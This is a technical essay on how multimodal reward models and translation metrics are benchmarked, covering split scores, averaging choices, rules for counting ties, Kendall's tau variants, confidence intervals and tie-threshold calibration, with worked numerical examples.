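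All the audio clips share a generator, and judges tend to do worse on such pairs, so the audio clips may be closer in quality. But the 3D objects also share a generator, and GPT-4o gets 77.7% on those, its second-best result of the nine. Sharing a generator doesn't seem to produce many ties either, since people called only 4% of the text-to-audio items ties, the lowest share in the benchmark.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Jin and colleagues trained MiniCPM-o 2.6, an open model that handles text, images and sound, on different sets of preference pairs. Before training it scored 54.8% on text-to-audio pairs with ties removed. After training only on pairs of written answers about images, it scored 63.6%. None of the training pairs contained sound, and the researchers kept the model's audio encoder, the part that turns sound into numbers for the rest of the network, unchanged.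 So the model got about nine points better at judging audio without any change to that part. It seems to have learned something general about comparing responses. (The training also changed the output from a written verdict to a score, which may account for some of the gain.)

The choice of generators can also make a split too easy. All the answers to the questions about audio come from two models, Qwen-Audio and Gemini 2.0 Flash. If people usually preferred one model's answers, a judge could do well by recognising that model's writing style, without using the audio. Gemini 2.0 Flash was also one of the judges tested, so on this split it was judging some of its own answers.

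Whether image or audio questions look harder for GPT-4o also depends on whether ties are counted. With ties removed, it scores 75.6% on questions about images and 71.0% on questions about audio. With ties included, it scores 61.7% on images and 62.8% on audio. People called 19% of the image items ties and 6% of the audio items, so a judge that seldom says "tie" loses more on images.

The four tasks of Hu and colleagues have similar differences. Gemini 3 Pro scores five points higher on reasoning than on text-to-image. But reasoning pairs have built-in correct answers, whereas text-to-image labels record people's preferences, and only the image-generation tasks went through the filter for difficulty. The share of pairs from the same generator differs as well. Working back from the published scores, it is about 57% for text-to-image and about 25% for reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro got 70.4% of the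 same-generator image pairs right and 79.7% of the others. With the mix of the reasoning task, its text-to-image score would be

$$0.25 \times 70.4 + 0.75 \times 79.7 = 77.4$$

which removes three of the five points. This is only a rough adjustment, but it shows how much of a gap between two tasks can come from how researchers paired the responses.

Small splits add random error. If a model is right 60% of the time, the standard error of its score on n independent pairs is

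$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{n}}$$

The image editing category in Jin and colleagues' benchmark has 207 items without ties, so the standard error is 3.4 points and a 95% interval extends almost seven points either way. The true interval is wider, because items that share a pair of images aren't independent.

### Dividing by criterion

Which of two responses is better can depend on the criterion. Liu and colleagues use the same three criteria for every video, whereas Jin and colleagues' criteria vary by prompt, so the reward model receives the criterion along with the prompt and responses. The benchmark Multi-Crit (CVPR 2026) also has separate labels for each criterion.

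An example from Jin and colleagues shows how a capable judge can err by straying from the criterion. The task is to edit a photo so that beer replaces a cup of coffee, and the criterion is that the beer should be easy to identify by its foam and colour. The annotators preferred image B. GPT-4o wrote that both images showed recognisable beer, then chose A because B had several glasses and had changed a nearby cupcake. Those are reasonable complaints about the edit, but they fall outside the criterion, on which GPT-4o's description implied a tie.

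To measure how common this is, Jin and colleagues first recorded each model's preference without giving it a criterion. They put an item in the "invariant" group if this preference matched the human label under the criterion, and in the "shifted" group if it conflicted with the label, so that the model would have to change its answer to be correct. Then they gave the model the criterion and measured its accuracy in each group. GPT-4o-mini was 26.32 points less accurate in the shifted group than in the invariant group, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 18.50 points less accurate.

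Part of these drops would appear even if the criteria made no difference. Suppose a model gets 95% of easy items right and 55% of hard ones, and the test has equal numbers of each. Suppose also that its two answers to each item are independent and that adding the criterion changes nothing. The items it got right the first time are mostly easy, and it gets 80% of them right the second time. The items it got wrong are 90% hard, and it gets 59% of them right the second time. That is a 21-point drop without any conflict between the model's preferences and the criterion. Some models surely do follow their own preferences over the criterion, as in the beer example, but the 26- and 18-point drops don't measure how much.

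A cleaner test would use pairs in which each item wins on a different criterion. If A wins on accuracy and B on beauty, a model that always favours A gets only one of the two criteria right, however easy the images are to see. The score would be the share of pairs on which the model gets both right. The existing labels for each criterion are enough for this, so no new annotation is needed.

Training results give independent evidence that following criteria is a separate skill. Jin and colleagues trained one version of their scalar reward model on general preferences plus 69,000 pairs with written criteria, and another on the general preferences alone. With ties removed, the average score over nine tasks was 73.7% with the criteria pairs and 65.9% without them. Leaving them out lowered the score on text answers from 85.8% to 62.3%, but slightly raised it on text-to-image pairs, from 67.1%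 to 68.0%. One possible reason is that an image which is better overall tends to be better on most criteria, while a written answer is more often better on some and worse on others.

Chen and colleagues have the reward model choose the criteria itself. From the prompt alone, their model picks the three most relevant of its 21 categories and gives them weights that add up to one. It then scores the response in each category and combines the scores:

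$$R(x,y) = \sum_{k} \alpha_k \, \sigma(s_k)$$

where α_k is the weight of category k (zero for the 18 it didn't pick), s_k is the response's score in that category, and σ squeezes each score into the range from 0 to 1. If a photo prompts the question "how many cups are on the table?", counting might get a weight of 0.6 and object location 0.3. A developer can then see that a response scored badly because of its counting. But the developer can't specify a criterion outside the 21, such as that the beer should have foam, and the model may pick criteria that the user doesn't care about.

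### How much the splits overlap

Testers learn little from running two tasks if the same models do well on both. Jin and colleagues calculated the Pearson correlation between models' scores on each pair of tasks. It is 1 when the scores rise together in a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. The correlations are between 0.8 and 0.9 among text, image and video understanding, and mostly between 0.7 and 0.8 among image, video and 3D generation.

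A correlation of 0.85 means that scores on one task account for about 72% of the variation in scores on the other (0.85 squared). But the models compared range from 3 billion parameters to the largest commercial systems of their time, and a stronger model tends to beat a much weaker one on every task, which alone produces high correlations. The correlations are therefore less useful for choosing between models of similar strength. For example, UnifiedReward, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to judge images and videos, has the highest score on generated video with ties removed, 79.8%, but scores only 46.9% on image editing.

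The training experiments with MiniCPM-o support the same grouping more directly, because they change the training data and measure the effect. Training on pairs of generated images and videos raised the 3D score from 54.9% to 77.3% with ties removed and cut the score on text answers from 74.0% to 59.8%. Training on text answers raised that score to 85.3% but cut the score on generated video from 61.2% to 49.8%. Skill at judging pictures carries over to other pictures, including rendered 3D objects, but gaining it can weaken a model's judgment of text. Testers could therefore drop one of the understanding tasks and lose little information, but they would lose a lot by leaving out all the generation tasks.

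Whole benchmarks overlap less. For ten models, Jin and colleagues compared the ranking on their benchmark with the ranking on VL-RewardBench, using the Spearman correlation. For n models without tied ranks it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

where d_i is the number of places between model i's two ranks. It is 1 when the rankings are identical and averages 0 when they are unrelated. The result was 0.457. With ten models, that corresponds to a typical difference of about three places (taking the root mean square), and two random rankings would typically differ by four.

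Jin and colleagues take the low correlation as a sign that extra modalities and free-form criteria make their benchmark different from earlier ones. But most VL-RewardBench pairs are ones that four small models got wrong, and that difference alone could reorder the models. With only ten models, a Spearman correlation also has to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the true correlation could be close to zero or quite strong.

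### Averaging over splits

Testers can combine split scores in two common ways. Overall accuracy divides all the correct verdicts by all the pairs, so large splits count for more. A macro average gives every split the same weight. With n_k pairs and accuracy a_k in each of K splits:

$$\text{overall} = \frac{\sum_k n_k a_k}{\sum_k n_k}, \qquad \text{macro} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k a_k$$

VL-RewardBench has three splits of very different sizes. About 60% of its pairs test whether a model notices hallucinations (descriptions of things that aren't in the image), 25% test reasoning, and 15% are general questions. Chen and colleagues report both averages for a range of models, and the choice reverses some rankings:

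| Model | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Overall | Macro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.1 | 67.6 | 70.5 | 65.8 | 62.4 |
| UnifiedReward | 76.2 | 58.6 | 65.0 | 62.8 | 66.6 |

GPT-4o beats UnifiedReward by 3.0 points on overall accuracy but trails it by 4.2 on the macro average. UnifiedReward's macro lead comes from the general questions, the smallest split, where each pair counts about four times as much as a hallucination pair. Neither average is more correct, since overall accuracy depends on how many pairs the researchers collected for each category, and the macro average depends on how many categories they chose. If they had divided hallucinations into objects, colours and numbers, hallucinations would dominate the macro average as well. A developer with a particular use in mind should weight the splits by how often each is relevant to that use.

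Readers can also use split scores to check an overall score. On VL-RewardBench, Jin and colleagues report that their own scalar reward model scored 81.5% on general questions, 94.2% on hallucinations and 60.4% on reasoning, with an overall accuracy of 76.3%. Weighted by the split sizes above, those scores should average about 84%. Either one of the figures is wrong or the scores come from a different mix of pairs, so their claim to the best result on the benchmark needs checking.

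Missing splits cause a further problem. Jin and colleagues average each model's scores over the tasks it supports. With ties included, Claude 3.5 Sonnet leads their table with 66.54%, and GPT-4o comes sixth with 64.62%. But Claude doesn't accept audio, so its figure is an average of seven tasks. GPT-4o's is an average of nine, including 62.75% on questions about audio and 44.53% on text-to-audio, which came from a separate audio version of the model. On the seven tasks that both models took, the comparison is:

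| Task, ties included | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Text answers | 76.74 | 78.18 |
| Questions about images | 61.55 | 61.74 |
| Questions about videos | 67.04 | 69.30 |
| Text to image | 61.69 | 59.33 |
| Text to video | 64.27 | 65.03 |
| Text to 3D | 68.54 | 70.86 |
| Image editing | 65.94 | 69.87 |
| Mean of the seven | 66.54 | 67.76 |

GPT-4o wins six of the seven and moves from sixth place to first among all the models. Its lead over Claude is only 25 correct verdicts out of 2,957, and another sample of pairs might reverse it. But the published order is due entirely to GPT-4o attempting two hard tasks that Claude skipped.

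The choice of shared tasks can change which model ranks higher. The scalar reward model that Jin and colleagues trained beats GPT-4o across all nine tasks, 65.36% to 64.62%, because of its audio scores, but loses across the seven tasks without audio, 64.81% to 67.76%. Both comparisons are fair. The nine-task figures suit developers who need audio, though they leave out Claude, and the seven-task figures suit those who don't.

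The same gap affects Jin and colleagues' claim that their model matches Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Multimodal RewardBench, with 70.5% against 72.0%. Their model has no score for toxicity, Claude's weakest category at 60.6%. Across the seven categories where both have scores, weighted equally, Claude averages 71.5% and their model 68.6%, so the difference grows from 1.5 to 2.9 points.

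## Ways of counting agreement when some pairs are ties

Every split score is calculated by counting verdicts on individual pairs. Two testers with the same verdicts can rank the same models in opposite orders if they count ties differently.

Many of the formulas come from machine translation, where researchers have long compared automatic scores with human ones. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) reviewed the existing formulas in *Ties Matter* and proposed the ties-included accuracy that Liu and colleagues later used for video. A translation metric scores each translation separately, like a scalar reward model. In the English-German data that Deutsch and colleagues used, people gave both translations the same score in 53% of pairs, mostly because neither contained an error.

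### Nine outcomes and five counts

The human verdict on a pair can be that the first response is better, that the second is better or that they tie, and the model's verdict can be any of the same three. That makes nine combinations, which reduce to five counts because the order of the responses doesn't matter.

| | Model: first is better | Model: tie | Model: second is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: first is better | C | T_m | D |
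| People: tie | T_h | T_hm | T_h |
| People: second is better | D | T_m | C |

C is the number of concordant pairs, on which people and the model pick the same winner. D is the number of discordant pairs, on which they pick opposite winners. T_h is the number of pairs that only people rated a tie, T_m the number that only the model rated a tie, and T_hm the number that both rated a tie. The five counts add up to N, the total number of pairs.

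### What a model's tie is worth

Ties-excluded accuracy leaves out the middle row of the table. If a model never says "tie", its accuracy is C/(C + D). If it does, the tester needs a rule for T_m, and there are three common ones.

The strictest rule counts each of these ties as an error. Li, He and colleagues (2026) use it in *IsoVRBench* for pairs they make by damaging a generated video in a known way, such as by shuffling its segments. People can nearly always see which version is worse, so a model that answers "tie" has missed a visible difference. A definition of accuracy can also imply this rule without mentioning ties. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (2026) defines accuracy as the share of pairs on which the better answer scores strictly higher, so equal scores count as errors.

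Under this rule, a model can score low just by tying often. LiFT, a video reward model with coarse scores, gets 19.5% on IsoVRBench, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. But it ties on 61% of the pairs and is right on about half of the rest. So it can't tell the videos apart, but it doesn't systematically prefer the damaged ones.

Giving half credit for ties avoids this problem. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) points out that half credit is what a model would earn on average if a coin toss settled each of its ties, so guessing scores 50% however often the model ties. The resulting score equals a standard statistic, the Mann-Whitney AUC. Under this rule, LiFT would score about 50% on IsoVRBench. Liu and colleagues break LiFT's ties at random when they compute its ties-excluded accuracy, which gives the same result apart from a little random noise.

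The most lenient rule leaves the model's ties out of the count. This is decided-pair accuracy, and a model can raise it by answering "tie" whenever it is unsure. *SVGFaith* (2026), a study of metrics for generated vector drawings, shows how much the choice of rule can matter. When the researchers kept their metric's scores the same but treated differences of up to 0.1 as ties, its accuracy fell from 89.8% to 74.8%, because it now tied on 21.3% of pairs. If people had a preference on every pair, the share of reversed pairs must have fallen too, from 10.2% to 3.9%. Giving ties half credit would then put the accuracy at 85.5%, and leaving them out would put it at 95.0%.

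Readers can sometimes work out which rule a paper used. When ties count as errors, treating more pairs as ties can't raise accuracy, because it never corrects a wrong verdict. *UrbanAlign* (2026), which compares city scenes on qualities such as safety and beauty, reports accuracy "excl. equal" that rises from 60.9% to 63.0% as its tie threshold widens. This figure therefore probably excludes the model's own ties, and part or all of the gain may come from excluding close pairs.

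A different method can sometimes judge the skipped pairs correctly. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a language-model judge that scored responses one at a time gave both responses the same score in 67% of pairs. The reference scores favoured one response in 3,662 of these tied pairs, and comparing the two responses directly identified it 78.5% of the time. Decided-pair accuracy would not penalise the judge for missing these differences.

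### Keeping the human ties

Ties-included accuracy keeps all nine cells and treats "tie" as an answer that can be right or wrong:

$$\text{ties-included accuracy} = \frac{C + T_{hm}}{C + D + T_h + T_m + T_{hm}}$$

Suppose people have labelled 100 pairs and called 20 of them ties. Model A never predicts a tie, and it ranks 64 of the other 80 pairs correctly. Model B predicts a tie for 15 of the human ties and for 10 of the 80 pairs with a winner. It ranks 54 of the other 70 pairs with a winner correctly, and it picks a winner for the remaining five human ties.

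| | C | D | T_h | T_m | T_hm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 64 | 16 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Model B | 54 | 16 | 5 | 10 | 15 |

These counts give the following accuracies:

| Rule | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ties excluded, model ties left out | C/(C + D) | 80.0% | 77.1% |
| Human ties excluded, model ties wrong | C/(C + D + T_m) | 80.0% | 67.5% |
| Human ties excluded, half credit for model ties | (C + T_m/2)/(C + D + T_m) | 80.0% | 73.8% |
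| Human ties kept, model ties left out | C/(C + D + T_h) | 64.0% | 72.0% |
| Ties-included accuracy | (C + T_hm)/N | 64.0% | 69.0% |

Model A beats Model B whenever the tester excludes the human ties, but loses whenever the tester keeps them. Decided-pair accuracy can be computed with or without the human ties, because it only requires leaving out the model's ties. A paper that reports it should state which pairs remain.

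Both models reverse 16 pairs, so they differ only in which pairs they call ties. Model A correctly picks ten more winners, and Model B correctly predicts 15 more ties. Ties-included accuracy gives each correct prediction equal weight, so Model B scores five points higher. Model B is the better choice if picking a winner on a tied pair is more than two-thirds (10 divided by 15) as harmful as predicting a tie on a decisive one. In best-of-N selection, the harm of picking a winner on a tied pair may be close to zero, because either of two equally good images is fine. In training it may be larger, because the generator learns from differences in score.

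### Kendall's tau and its variants

Translation researchers have mostly reported Kendall's tau, a rank correlation from 1938, instead of accuracy. Tau is 1 when two sets of scores put every pair in the same order and −1 when they put every pair in opposite orders. The metrics competition at the Workshop on Machine Translation (WMT) has changed its formula for tau several times, mainly because of ties. The numbers in three of the names of these versions stand for the years in which researchers proposed them.

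| Variant | Formula | Human ties | Ties only by the model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tau-b | (C − D)/√((C + D + T_h)(C + D + T_m)) | Lower the score if the model picks a winner, ignored otherwise | Lower the score | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| tau-10 | (C − D − T_m)/(C + D + T_m) | Ignored | Count as reversed pairs | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| tau-13 | (C − D)/(C + D) | Ignored | Ignored | 0.60 | 0.54 |
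| tau-14 | (C − D)/(C + D + T_m) | Ignored | Count as zero, which pulls the score toward zero | 0.60 | 0.48 |

In tau-b, one-sided ties lower the score only in the sense that they enlarge the denominator, so they too pull it toward zero.

The last three variants are the three ties-excluded accuracies on another scale. Doubling an accuracy and subtracting 1 gives tau-10 if model ties count as wrong, tau-13 if they are left out, and tau-14 if they get half credit. For Model B, an accuracy of 0.675 becomes 2 × 0.675 − 1 = 0.35. Choosing among these variants therefore means choosing how to score a model's ties. None of the four formulas includes T_hm, so none gives a model credit for correctly predicting a tie.

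Tau-10 gives especially low scores to models that tie often. MaTESe, a translation metric that counts errors and so produces many equal scores, had a tau-10 of −0.459 on the English-German data. Deutsch and colleagues found that breaking its ties at random would raise this to about 0.15, even though random choices add no information about the translations.

### Six translations, fifteen pairs

Deutsch and colleagues use a small example to show what the older formulas miss. People give six translations the scores 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2. Metric 1 scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1, and metric 2 scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5.

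Six translations make 15 pairs. Four of them have a human score of 0, so six of the pairs are ties. Eight pairs compare a 0 with the 1 or the 2, and one pair compares the 1 with the 2. Metric 1 gets the six ties and those eight pairs right but reverses the last pair. Metric 2 orders all nine untied pairs correctly but scores one translation higher in each of the six ties.

| | C | D | T_h | T_m | T_hm | Ties-included accuracy | tau-b | tau-10, tau-13 and tau-14 |
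|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric 1 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Metric 2 | 9 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 1.00 |

Metric 2 has a tau-b of 9/√(15 × 9), or 0.77, so the two metrics look almost equal by this measure. The three WMT variants give metric 2 a score of 1.00, the same as they would give a metric that copied the human scores. Only ties-included accuracy clearly favours metric 1, with 14 correct pairs to metric 2's 9.

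If higher scores mean better translations, metric 2 ranks the best translation first and metric 1 doesn't. Metric 2 is therefore the better choice for best-of-N selection, regardless of ties-included accuracy. The example shows that the older formulas can't measure how well a metric recognises ties, but how much that skill matters depends on the use.

None of these formulas accounts for the size of a difference, either. They penalise reversing two nearly equal translations as much as reversing a perfect one and a useless one. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) criticises ties-included accuracy for this and proposes correlating the sizes of the differences instead.

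### How undefined correlations reward ties

Translation researchers often compute a correlation separately for each source sentence, across the 15 or so systems that translated it, and then average the results. If a metric gives every translation of a sentence the same score, then C, D and T_h are all zero, and tau-b becomes zero divided by zero. In practice researchers drop that sentence from the average, so a metric that ties all the translations of hard sentences is not evaluated on them.

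Deutsch and colleagues tested this on Metric-X, one of the best metrics in the 2022 competition. They sorted its scores into equally wide buckets, so that translations with similar scores became tied. With few buckets, many sentences dropped out and the average tau-b rose much higher, even though bucketing had removed information from the scores.

The same effect changed a comparison in the real competition data, without anyone trying to exploit it. MaTESe had a tau-b of 0.281 and Metric-X had 0.270, but MaTESe's average covered only 773 sentences, while Metric-X's covered 1,133. On those 773 sentences, Metric-X scored 0.296.

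Counting an undefined correlation as zero would close the loophole, but it would also penalize a metric for tying translations that people had tied too. Ties-included accuracy doesn't need this fix because its denominator counts every pair, including ties.

Human raters can also cause the problem. In *How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?*, Doostmohammadi, Holmström and Kuhlmann (2024) had people rate answers from 1 to 3, and ties made up 56% of pairs on average. In one task every answer got a 1, which leaves correlations undefined for every metric. The researchers therefore used ties-included accuracy. WMT has since adopted it for scoring single translations, and it was still a main measure in the 2025 competition that Lavie (2025) describes in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*. *Improving Statistical Significance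 in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024) notes that exact ties almost never occur when researchers compare whole systems by their average scores. Researchers can safely ignore ties in that case.

### What guessing would score

With ties excluded, random guessing scores 50% on average and a perfect model scores 100%. With ties included, a model that never predicts a tie gets every human tie wrong, so it can't score above 1 − p, where p is the share of pairs that humans judged to be ties. A model that always predicts a tie scores p, and one that always picks a winner at random scores (1 − p)/2 on average.

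Testers usually choose a tie threshold for each scalar reward model, so they also need to know what random scores would get with the best threshold. Suppose the threshold makes the model say "tie" on a fraction q of the pairs. Because the scores are random, q is the same for human ties and for decisive pairs, and the expected accuracy is

$$qp + (1-q)\,\frac{1-p}{2}$$

This is a straight line in q, so its maximum is at one end. The tester does best by never calling a tie (q = 0) or by always calling one (q = 1), and the reference level is

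$$\max\left(p,\ \frac{1-p}{2}\right)$$

The two values are equal when p is one third.

| Tie share | Ceiling for a model that never ties | Always "tie" | Coin tosses | Random scores, best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 10% | 45% | 45% |
| 20% | 80% | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| 33.3% | 66.7% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% |

A ties-included accuracy of 55% would thus be well above guessing when 20% of pairs are ties, but only slightly above guessing when 50% are. In Jin and colleagues' benchmark, the highest possible score for a model that never predicts a tie is 96% on text-to-audio pairs and 81% on questions about images, so the same score on the two tasks doesn't indicate the same skill.

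A metric that calls every pair a tie can be hard to beat. Deutsch and colleagues included a constant metric that gives every translation the same score. It got 53.4% on the English-German data and ranked fourth out of 18, while Metric-X came eleventh with 32.5%. Metric-X almost never produces equal scores, so it could score at most about 47%. It ranked roughly 70% of the decisive pairs correctly. Once each metric had its own tie threshold, Metric-X came first with 60.5% and the constant metric came last.

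Liu and colleagues also report a baseline of random scores with the best threshold. Their appendix gives its expected ties-included accuracy as max(1/2, p), where p is the share of human ties. But they define the measure as three-way accuracy over all pairs, so the first term should be (1 − p)/2, because picking a winner on a human tie always counts as wrong. The first term would be 1/2 if a tester gave half credit for picking a winner on a human tie but no credit for saying "tie" on a decisive pair. It would also be 1/2 if the tester dropped the human ties when the model never says "tie" and kept them when it always does, but then the two terms would describe different sets of pairs.

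Their own results fit the corrected formula better. Four of their five random baselines are below 50% (33.67%, 41.86%, 47.42% and 37.25%), which would be impossible, apart from small chance variations, if the expected value were at least 1/2. The older benchmark GenAI-Bench has 1,891 pairs, and Li, He and colleagues count 1,270 after discarding ties, so 32.8% of the pairs are ties. The corrected formula then gives 33.6%, and the published baseline is 33.67%. The fit is worse for the overall labels of VideoGen-RewardBench, where the counts in the two papers imply 39.7% and the published baseline is 41.86%, though these figures may not refer to the same set of labels.

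### Precision and recall for ties

Ties-included accuracy combines two skills, recognising ties and picking winners. Model B scored 69% in the example with 100 pairs. A model that never predicted a tie but ranked 69 of the 80 decisive pairs correctly would also score 69%, and a developer would want to know which one they had.

Deutsch and colleagues separate the skills with precision and recall. Tie precision is the share of the model's ties that people also called ties, and tie recall is the share of human ties that the model found:

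$$\text{tie precision} = \frac{T_{hm}}{T_{hm}+T_m}, \qquad \text{tie recall} = \frac{T_{hm}}{T_{hm}+T_h}$$

For picking winners, the equivalent figures are

$$\text{ranking precision} = \frac{C}{C+D+T_h}, \qquad \text{ranking recall} = \frac{C}{C+D+T_m}$$

Ranking precision is decided-pair accuracy with the human ties kept, and ranking recall is ties-excluded accuracy with model ties counted as wrong.

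| | Tie precision | Tie recall | Ranking precision | Ranking recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | undefined | 0% | 64% | 80% |
| Model B | 60% | 75% | 72% | 67.5% |
| Never ties, 69 of 80 correct | undefined | 0% | 69% | 86.3% |

A model that predicted ties at random would have a tie precision of 20% here, the same as the share of pairs that are ties, so Model B's 60% is well above chance. However, Model B also predicts ties on ten decisive pairs, which lowers its ranking recall.

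Researchers often combine precision and recall into one number, F1, which is twice their product divided by their sum. Deutsch and colleagues found that COMET-22, another translation metric, had a much higher F1 for ties than for rankings at almost every threshold, and concluded that it predicts ties more reliably than rankings. The share of ties in the data explains some of this difference, so tie F1, like accuracy, needs to be compared with the score from guessing. On data where 53% of pairs are ties, a metric that always predicted a tie would have a precision of 53%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of about 0.70.

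### Confidence intervals for the difference between two models

Is Model B's five-point lead in ties-included accuracy more than luck? Both models judged the same 100 pairs, so the tester should look at the pairs one by one. Let b be the number of pairs that only Model B got right and a the number that only Model A got right. Pairs that both got right, or both got wrong, don't affect the difference. The difference in accuracy and its standard error are

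$$\hat d = \frac{b-a}{n}, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{a+b-\frac{(b-a)^2}{n}}$$

and a 95% interval is roughly the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

The accuracies alone don't determine a and b, because they don't show how far the models' errors overlap. Model B got all 15 human ties right, and Model A got them all wrong. If Model A was also right on every decisive pair that Model B ranked correctly, b is 15 and a is 10. The standard error is then 5.0 points, and the interval runs from about −5 to +15. If the models' errors overlap as little as possible, b is 31 and a is 26, and the interval runs from −10 to +20. Both intervals include zero, so 100 pairs are too few to show which model has the higher ties-included accuracy. With the same proportions, a tester would need about 380 to 870 pairs for the interval to exclude zero, depending on how far the errors overlap. An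 interval that excludes zero is a common standard for calling a difference real, and *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) applies it to models that label the parts of an image.

Treating the two accuracies as if they came from separate samples would give a standard error of 6.7 points. When two models make similar errors, the paired calculation is more precise, so it can detect a smaller difference with the same data.

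The simple formula fails for decided-pair accuracy because each model leaves out different pairs, but the bootstrap still works. The tester draws n pairs at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and computes the difference between the two accuracies. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. If the tester chose tie thresholds on the same data, each repetition should choose them again, or the interval will be too narrow. *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation* (2026) reports how many pairs of systems each metric can separate in a bootstrap test. It also reports each metric's tie rate, which shows how often the metric fails to separate systems on single examples.

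Pairs that share a prompt aren't independent. VideoGen-RewardBench has 26,457 pairs but only 420 prompts, or 63 pairs per prompt, and many of those pairs share a video. If the per-pair differences between two models have a correlation of 0.05 within a prompt, the variance of the average difference is 1 + 62 × 0.05 = 4.1 times as large as for independent pairs. The benchmark then gives only as much precision as about 6,500 independent pairs, and the confidence interval is twice as wide. A tester can account for this by resampling whole prompts, with all their pairs, in the bootstrap instead of single pairs.

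## How a model's output becomes a preference or a tie

Every rule for counting ties needs a verdict of A, B or tie from the model, but few models produce one directly. A scalar reward model returns a score for each response and a generative judge returns text, so the tester has to decide which outputs count as a tie.

### Why scalar scores need a threshold

Two scalar scores are almost never equal, so calling a tie requires a threshold on their difference. For example, the translation metrics Metric-X and COMET-22 gave equal scores to only 0.7% and 1.3% of the English-German pairs that Deutsch and colleagues used, although people called more than half of those pairs ties.

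A threshold works only if human ties tend to have smaller score differences than other pairs, and ordinary training doesn't guarantee that. When Liu and colleagues trained a video reward model with the standard Bradley-Terry loss, it gave many human ties sizeable score differences, much like those of pairs with a clear winner. No threshold can separate two groups of pairs whose score differences look the same. (A model trained on ties as well put them close to zero.)

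Thresholds also can't be shared between models, because each model scores on its own scale. The best threshold for the English-German data was 0.04 for Metric-X and 4.65 for another metric, MS-COMET-22. Deutsch and colleagues therefore proposed tie calibration, which finds the best threshold for each model separately.

### Tie calibration step by step

The algorithm needs the model's scores and the human labels for a set of pairs:

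1. Compute the absolute difference between the two scores in every pair.
2. Sort the pairs from the smallest difference to the largest.
3. Set the threshold to zero and compute the ties-included accuracy.
4. Raise the threshold to the next difference on the list, so that the pair with that difference becomes a tie, and update the accuracy.
5. Repeat until every pair is a tie, then keep the threshold that gave the highest accuracy.

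Nothing is lost by trying only the observed differences, since the accuracy can't change between them. In this invented example with ten pairs, the model gets five right at a threshold of zero:

| Score difference | Human label | Change when the pair becomes a tie | Correct out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Tie | +1 | 6 |
| 0.1 | Winner, model wrong | 0 | 6 |
| 0.2 | Tie | +1 | 7 |
| 0.3 | Winner, model right | −1 | 6 |
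| 0.6 | Tie | +1 | 7 |
| 0.8 | Winner, model right | −1 | 6 |
| 1.1 | Winner, model right | −1 | 5 |
| 1.5 | Winner, model right | −1 | 4 |
| 1.9 | Winner, model wrong | 0 | 4 |
| 2.4 | Winner, model right | −1 | 3 |

Thresholds of 0.2 and 0.6 both reach the best accuracy, 70%. A small test can therefore give a definite best accuracy but leave the best threshold very uncertain.

Comparing n responses with one another gives n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Sorting the pairs takes most of the time, so the running time is O(n² log n). A benchmark with m fixed pairs needs only O(m log m), which is a fraction of a second for a few thousand pairs. Deutsch and colleagues had up to 395 million pairs, so they searched a random sample instead. Samples of 10% were enough. The largest errors they saw were 0.0025 in the threshold and 0.004 percentage points in the accuracy.

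The same search can maximise other measures, but not all are suitable. Deutsch and colleagues warn against tau-13, because the search could raise it just by turning wrong verdicts into ties. Decided-pair accuracy has the same problem.

Tie calibration also assumes that a given score difference means the same thing for good and bad responses. Deutsch and colleagues tried relative differences instead and saw little change. The ties that calibration added for Metric-X were mostly between translations with high scores. This suited the data, where most human ties were between two flawless translations. Deutsch and colleagues suggest first finding the score above which a translation counts as perfect, then calibrating a threshold for the remaining pairs. This approach could also suit images judged on a criterion that both can fully satisfy, such as "the door is blue".

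### When calling a tie pays

Consider all the pairs with roughly the same score difference. Let t be the share of them that people called ties, and let a be the share of the others on which the model picks the right winner. If the model picks a winner every time, it gets a fraction (1 − t)a of these pairs right. If it calls them all ties, it gets t right. Calling a tie is better when

$$t > (1-t)\,a \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad t > \frac{a}{1+a}$$

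When the difference in scores is very small, a is close to one half, because a model that scores the better response 0.001 higher in some pairs will score it 0.001 lower in about as many others. Putting a = 1/2 into the condition gives t > 1/3, so calling the closest pairs ties helps only if people called more than a third of them ties.

As the score difference grows, the model picks the winner more reliably, so a larger share of pairs must be human ties to justify a tie verdict. If a Bradley-Terry model's probabilities are accurate, then at a difference of 1 it picks the right winner in 73% of the pairs where humans have a preference. A tie verdict is then more likely to be correct than picking a winner only if more than 42% of the pairs are human ties. This threshold reaches its maximum of 50% when the model always picks the right winner.

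The share of ties among the closest pairs depends on two things: the tie share p of the whole test, and how strongly the model's scores concentrate human ties near zero. Let c be the concentration, meaning how many times more likely a human tie is to have a near-zero difference than a pair with a winner. The one-third condition then becomes

$$c > \frac{1-p}{2p}$$

| Tie share of the test | Concentration needed for a tie verdict to pay |
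|---|---|
| 12% | 3.7 |
| 23% | 1.7 |
| 33.3% | 1.0 |
| 41% | 0.7 |
| 53% | 0.4 |

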